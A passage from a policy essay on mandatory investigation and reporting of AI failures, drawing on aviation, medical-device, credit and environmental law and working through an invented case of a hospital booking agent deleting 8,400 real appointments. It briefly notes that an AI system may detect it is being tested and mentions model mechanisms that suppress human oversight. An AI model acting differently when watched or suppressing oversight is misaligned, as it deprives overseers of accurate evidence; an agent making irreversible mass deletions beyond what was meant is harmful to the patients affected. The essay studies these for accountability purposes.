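Federal law also bars litigants from using any part of the board's accident report, including its analysis and finding of probable cause, in a civil lawsuit for damages. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports and hire their own experts to interpret the facts, and victims' families regularly sue and win. The bar does not apply to criminal cases, and the board lets the FBI lead the investigation if an accident appears to have been a deliberate crime.

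Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near-misses confidentially through a separate channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA because NASA does not regulate airlines. If someone breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. This protection covers individuals, not companies. Under a similar system for AI, an engineer who disconnected a monitoring system by mistake could report it without first asking the company's lawyers.

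Denmark provides unusually direct evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, made it an offence not to report, and promised confidentiality and freedom from penalties in most cases. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. Because the law introduced protection and compulsion together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the rise shows that a duty to report and a promise of protection can work in the same system, and that the 15 earlier reports gave a very poor picture of what was going wrong.

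The Danish approach is broader than the one Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would initially require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting, partly because they share the Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad duties would overwhelm the system. That risk is greater for AI than for air traffic control, where there is already an agreed definition of when two aircraft are too close.

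### Medical devices, where manufacturers investigate themselves

The American system for medical devices is much closer to what AI developers do now. A manufacturer that learns that its device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one, must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. It must also investigate the event and evaluate the cause, but no independent board normally checks its conclusion. Under the regulations, a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

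Under-reporting has been a problem for decades. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, so this is mainly evidence about voluntary reporting. Compulsory reporting by manufacturers works better but still imperfectly. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports in the *BMJ* and found that about 71% had arrived within the 30-day limit and about 9% after more than six months. They could not count the reports that manufacturers never sent.

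In 2002 Guidant, which made implanted defibrillators, discovered that one model could short-circuit, and corrected the design. But it kept selling units it had already built, and told doctors about the fault only in 2005, after a 21-year-old patient had died. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its reports to the FDA, and paid more than $296 million. A law requiring Guidant only to find the cause would have achieved nothing, because the company did that anyway. The law would also have needed to require disclosure and provide a way to check that it had happened.

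### How far the comparison with aviation holds

An air-crash investigator usually has two recorders built to survive the crash and can rely on well-tested physics. An AI investigator may find that someone has reset the agent's environment or deleted the transcript, and must use methods whose reliability researchers dispute. The AI system may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with aircraft.

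The difference in evidence between aviation and AI is partly a result of law. Aircraft carry recorders because regulators require them, but the rules can fall short. After a panel blew out of a 737 Max in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder recorded over the accident because it kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off. Boeing also could not produce records of the factory work on the panel. A rule that required developers to keep transcripts and model weights after an incident would leave AI investigators better placed than those who investigated the blowout.

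Investigators of AI failures would have one large advantage over aviation investigators. A developer can run a saved model through the same task hundreds of times, but nobody can repeat a crash with the same aircraft and crew.

When two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, engineers did not fully understand metal fatigue in pressurised cabins. British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin failed. The inquiry improved the science that later investigators relied on. Compulsory AI investigations might improve interpretability in the same way, but a description of a model's activations is much easier to dispute than a failed cabin that any engineer could examine.

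Speed is a more serious difficulty. The NTSB commonly takes one to two years to complete a major investigation, and its findings remain useful because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. AI developers replace models within months. An AI board that took as long as the NTSB would mostly explain retired models, although its findings about training methods, monitoring and test environments could still apply to their successors. It would therefore need to publish findings on those subjects before it finished studying the model.

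### Whether reporting made flying safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. These figures do not show what caused the roughly 39-fold improvement. Over the same period, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, collision-avoidance equipment and more accurate weather forecasts. The risk roughly halved every decade, with no sudden drop when the American near-miss reporting system began in 1976.

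The accident that led to that system shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it. A shared reporting system might well have prevented the crash. But that same month the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these could have prevented many such crashes whether or not anyone filed a report.

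Investigators' findings often lead to technical fixes, so reporting and investigation do not simply compete with those fixes. The best evidence for investigation comes from individual cases like the Comet, where a new design can be traced to a finding. The overall accident rate cannot show how much safety would have improved without investigation. Medical devices give reason to doubt that reports are enough, since the FDA receives enormous numbers of them and manufacturers still decide much of what they contain.

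### What a safe harbour for AI should cover

A safe harbour for AI could borrow from a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes the law as one of several mandates through which the US government has moved away from purely voluntary rules. The law requires certain companies to report serious attacks. In exchange, litigants cannot obtain the report, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, and filing it does not waive legal privilege. Records that exist for any other reason remain available to the courts.

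That distinction would work for AI. The law could protect a causal report's analysis, conclusions and confidence ratings, so that an engineer could write "we should have tested this" without plaintiffs using it in court. It could also reduce penalties for violations that a developer promptly reports, and preserve privilege over anything the developer shows an investigator. This would remove the incentive to run two investigations.

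Courts should still be able to obtain the transcripts, the weights, the training records and any emails from before the incident, and people who were harmed should still be able to bring claims. Regulators should keep the power to order a fix. Protection should not cover intentional or reckless conduct, or reports that are late, false or materially incomplete. GovAI has suggested trying out safe harbours, and a trial would be wise because nobody yet knows how much more AI developers would disclose under a safe harbour.

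The obvious objection is that such a law would shield negligence. In the calculation above, the $80 million that the developer saves by being candid would otherwise go to the people it harmed. Losing access to the report would also hurt them more than it hurts the families of air-crash victims. Those families can hire an engineer to study the wreckage and the board's factual reports, but someone harmed by an AI agent usually cannot hire anyone to re-run the model, because only the developer has it. If the law excluded the developer's explanation from court and did nothing else, it could make a valid claim impossible to prove.

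A court could meet much of this objection by letting the plaintiff's expert examine the preserved evidence and run tests on the developer's premises, under an order to keep trade secrets confidential. But the plaintiff would then have to spend considerable money establishing a cause the developer had already found. A legislature could require the developer to pay for that work, or it could allow the factual part of the developer's report into evidence and protect only the analysis. The second option is cheaper and has long been used in aviation. A jury could then learn that the agent submitted a harmful form in 12% of re-runs with the original instructions and in 1% with a prohibition added, but not that the developer called the missing prohibition a mistake.

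## Four versions of the duty, tested on one failure

A law on explaining AI failures could require very different amounts of work. There are four main versions:

1. **Notification:** the developer or deployer tells an authority that the failure happened, and nothing more.
2. **Causal report:** both preserve their evidence, and the developer reports the causes and how confident it is in each.
3. **Mechanistic finding:** the developer must also identify what happened inside the model.
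4. **Independent investigation:** in the gravest cases, outsiders investigate, with white-box access to the model.

### An agent deletes a hospital's appointments

The following example and its numbers are invented, though Wei and Heim mention a real case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

A hospital manages its bookings with an agent that runs on a developer's model over the internet. Before a new booking system opens, an administrator tells the agent to "clear out all the test appointments", meaning the dummy entries that staff created while setting it up. The agent instead deletes 8,400 appointments for blood tests, scans and other medical tests, including 2,100 upcoming ones. The hospital restores most of them from the previous night's backup but loses 310 bookings made since then. One patient misses an urgent scan.

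Someone at the hospital or the developer could write a notification in an hour, giving the date, the model, the number of records and the missed scan. If several hospitals sent similar notices, a regulator could warn the others. It could recommend very little from a single notice, because it would not know why the agent deleted the records.

Work on a causal report has to begin before the failure, because some of the evidence disappears almost at once. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it is lost. Activations in the chip's memory go first, sometimes before the model has finished answering. Next is the model's full input, including any records it retrieved, which is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. Weights and training records last longest, but the organisation that first suffers the harm can seldom get access to them. A preservation duty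 would have to cover the hospital too, because it has the database log and the agent's permissions.

The developer then repeats the task on a copy of the database, 200 times under each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deletes real appointments |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 58 (29%) |
| "Dummy appointments" instead of "test appointments" | 0 |
| Original instruction, with all free-text notes removed from the records | 55 (27.5%) |
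| Original instruction, with the model version that the developer replaced nine days before the failure | 12 (6%) |

The developer can report with high confidence that the deletion would not have happened without the ambiguous word. It can also report that a malicious instruction hidden in the notes is an unlikely cause, since removing the notes made almost no difference. If the update never prevented a deletion, there is a roughly 80% chance that the old version would not have deleted the appointments. The hospital can now require a person to approve mass deletions, and the developer can warn other customers or restore the old version. Neither the hospital nor the developer knows what in the new version's training made the mistake more common.

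The developer also has to share what it finds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU law requires AI providers to investigate incidents but does not specifically require them to report the result. Under such a rule, other hospitals might never hear about the faulty version.

To produce a mechanistic finding, the developer's interpretability researchers would run the saved transcript through the model again and look for a representation of the other meaning of "test". If they found one, and strengthening it cut deletions from 58 runs to 22 while random edits of the same size only cut them to 54, that would be good evidence that the representation affects deletions. It would also be a reason to train the model to ask when an instruction has two meanings. If no edit made a difference, or two tools produced different results, the law would still require a finding, so the developer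 would have to choose one. The hospital would need an approval step in any case.

If the patient who missed the scan died, independent investigators might take over. They could choose their own re-runs, examine both versions of the model and question staff. They might learn that the developer's testers had noticed the new version deleting files too readily, or that the hospital had switched off an approval step because it slowed people down. Trout and colleagues consider such findings as important as the technical analysis, and note that aviation investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. The inquiry could take months, and the investigators would use the same imperfect interpretability tools as the developer.

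### The same failure with a downloadable model

Now suppose the hospital runs a downloadable model on its own servers. The developer can't monitor the model and may never hear about the deletion, so a notification duty that applied only to developers would achieve nothing. Under the EU's AI Act, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe it, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. But a booking agent might not count as high-risk.

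Some of the investigation becomes easier because the hospital has the exact weights, and a hash can show that nobody has changed them since. Any competent laboratory could repeat the task or study the activations. With an online service, the developer may update or retire the model before anyone examines it.

But the hospital has no interpretability researchers, and the developer doesn't have the transcript, which is full of patients' details. Neither could produce a mechanistic finding alone. Independent investigators could combine the evidence, but they would need the developer's training records to explain why this version makes the mistake. The developer may be in another country. It can publish a corrected model, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

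### A near-miss in the developer's own tests

In another variation, the developer believes it is testing the agent on a copy of the hospital's bookings, but a configuration error has connected the test to the live database. The agent orders the deletion, but the database rejects it because a nightly backup has locked the records. Nobody outside the company notices.

The evidence is better than in either of the other cases, because the developer has the transcript, the weights, the training records and the original test environment. Yet the law requires the least in this case. The American state laws would not cover a blocked deletion, and European duties may not apply before a model is on the market. GovAI would extend reporting to cases like this one.

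A legislature would also have to decide how early on the path to actual harm the duty should apply. Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, from a situation, in which that flaw meets a real environment. Here, the agent's readiness to delete records on an ambiguous instruction is a hazard, and connecting the agent to the live database creates a situation. The blocked deletion is a near-miss. Developers constantly find hazards in testing, so a duty to report every one would be a heavy burden. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers still favour broad reporting, because harms that look minor individually may be severe together.

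| Duty | Online model | Downloadable model | Near-miss in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Works, but gives no cause | Works only if the hospital must report | Works only if the law covers near-misses and internal tests |
| Causal report | Works if both organisations keep their records | Mostly works, but the hospital needs technical help | Works best, because one company has all the evidence |
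| Mechanistic finding | Possible, but may be unreliable | Fails unless the hospital and the developer cooperate | Most practical here, but may still be unreliable |
| Independent investigation | Works, but slowly | Works if investigators can obtain the training records | Works if potential harm is enough to trigger it |

### What credit and data-protection law already requires

American lenders, including those that use automated systems to assess credit, already have to give specific reasons when they refuse it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* interprets this duty to mean that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor, such as "length of residence", counted against the applicant.

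Even selecting the reasons from a credit score takes some judgement, because the CFPB accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 15 for existing debts. People who only just passed average 22 and 24, so employment is the larger shortfall, by 12 points to 9. All applicants average 24 and 32, so debt is the larger shortfall, by 17 points to 14. Both answers are legitimate, even though the lender knows every step of the calculation, so lawmakers should not expect a single "real reason" from a model with billions of weights.

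The duty to give reasons remains, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on it. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms among the 67 documents withdrawn in May 2025. The consumer-law organisation NCLC notes that the CFPB did not question what the documents said. The CFPB also amended the underlying regulation in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes.

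European data-protection law goes further. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A company cannot meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible, and the system's complexity does not excuse it from explaining. Telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

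This accepted form of explanation closely resembles a counterfactual re-run, so the ruling is a better precedent for causal reports than for mechanistic findings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts that, for agents that take many steps, compliance with explanation rules will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning.

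The comparison with lending has limits. A lender that cannot explain a complicated model can switch to a simpler one, but no simple model could do the hospital agent's work. Other developers also need to know more than a customer challenging a loan refusal, because they are trying to prevent the same failure in different systems.

### Objections to a compulsory mechanistic finding

The Austrian case also shows how an explanation can mislead. According to the court in Vienna that referred the case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information showing that her credit was very good, although it had assessed her as not creditworthy. Developers could mislead people about a model's activations much more easily, even without meaning to. Suppose their methods find the right internal cause in 30 out of 100 failures, and the law requires every report to name a cause. The regulator would receive 30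 correct explanations and 70 wrong ones, with no easy way to tell them apart.

Supporters could reply that the law should accept "no reliable finding" as an answer. That would largely meet the objection, but it would turn a duty to find the internal cause into a duty to look for it. The law could make the search more manageable by naming particular mechanisms, such as those that suppress human oversight, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes as a realistic subject for near-term research.

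A duty to look could still reward developers that look badly. Suppose two companies each have ten failures in which the model registered a warning internally but did not act on it. One company's tools detect 80% of such cases and the other's detect 10%. The first company reports about eight and the second about one, so the company with worse tools appears to have safer models. Product liability may also make it harder for companies to collect incidents at all, according to an essay from the AI Incident Database. A safe harbour would make candour less risky, but it would not improve anyone's tools. A regulator could address poor tools more directly by requiring every developer to run the same basic tests and publish how often its tools find planted causes. Readers could then give little weight to a report of "nothing found" from a developer whose tools usually miss them.

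The duty might also favour large companies, which have interpretability teams, saved versions of their models and spare computing power. A smaller developer would have to hire outsiders and give them access to its weights. A legislature could exempt smaller developers, as the American state laws do for some duties, but then those developers' failures would go without a mechanistic explanation. Causal reports are less of a problem for smaller developers. The hospital investigation needed 800 re-runs, which would cost $4,000 at $5 each, although building a realistic copy of the booking system would cost more.

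### Rules that demanded technology nobody had

Supporters' best argument may be that a mechanistic duty would push developers to improve their methods. Environmental law offers precedents for this. Miller and Solomon's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* describes how California began setting future limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, even if no technology yet existed to meet them. The US government adopted this approach, known as technology forcing, in the Clean Air Act of 1970.

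It worked well for cars. A report published by the California Air Resources Board found that the federal standards of 1975 and 1979–1981 led directly to new emission controls, at significant cost. Almost all carmakers installed catalytic converters to meet the first standards, and a more advanced kind to meet the later ones. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026). It also worked for power plants. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) credits Clean Air Act rules with spurring commercially viable scrubbers, which remove around 90% of the sulphur from flue gases.

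But technology forcing can also fail. A paper on the National Academies website describes California's 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles as overreach. The state had to scale it back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. Deadlines can also be hard to enforce, because American environmental officials were often reluctant to shut down factories that missed them. A government might be just as reluctant to withdraw a popular model over its developer's failure to explain one deletion.

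The most important difference is that an inspector can test a car's exhaust without trusting the manufacturer, but has no comparable test of whether a mechanistic explanation of a real failure is true. A duty to produce explanations might therefore push developers to write more convincing reports without making their methods more accurate.

A better target for technology forcing would be performance on failures whose causes are known. An independent laboratory could plant faults in copies of a developer's model and require the developer's researchers to find, for example, half of them two years from now and 80% four years from now, with few false alarms. This target would be measurable, like an exhaust limit. Developers might get better at finding planted faults without getting much better at finding natural ones, so the laboratory should also include natural failures whose causes have already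 been established by re-runs.

### What a verifiable report would contain

An explanation is verifiable if another team with the same access could repeat the work and discover that it was wrong. A report on the hospital failure would need at least these parts:

| Part | What the developer must provide | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | A list of records, who holds them, a hash of each, and anything missing | Transcript, database log, both versions of the model; the original activations are gone |
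| Rival causes tested | Causes listed before testing, with every result | Ambiguous wording, a hidden instruction, the model update |
| Error rates | How often each method fails on cases with known answers | A probe for ambiguity detects 70% of known cases and raises false alarms in 5% of others |
| Confidence | A separate rating for each claim, with the evidence behind it | High for the wording, medium for the update, low for any claim about what the model understood |
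| Unknowns | What nobody has established, and what evidence might settle it | Which part of the training made the mistake more common |

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that would help here. Reporters describe what the system did separately from why they think it did so, and mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. They can file an initial report, follow-ups and a final version under the same incident number. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend storing logs so that anyone can detect unauthorised changes.

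Investigators should also grade each claim by the level of access it is based on, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend, and record anything they could not obtain, so that readers don't mistake a lack of access for a lack of evidence.

Readers need the error rates to judge a positive result, because many detections are false alarms when a state is rare. If the investigators had put the chance that the model registered the ambiguity at 10% before the test, a detection would raise it only to about 61% at the error rates in the table.

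The list of unknowns should be specific enough for someone to act on. If a developer writes "We have the training records for the new version but have not compared them with those for the old one", the regulator knows what to ask for next, which would not be true if the developer wrote only "Further research is needed".
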